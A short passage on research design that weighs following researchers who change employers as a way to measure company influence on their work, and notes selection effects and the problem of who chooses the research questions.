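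A cheaper approach would be to follow individual researchers who change employers and compare their work before and after the move. This would only partly deal with the problem that companies hire people who already share their interests, because someone may change jobs to study something new. Matching questions would leave out any influence companies have over which questions researchers choose, so a second study would have to let the teams pick their own.
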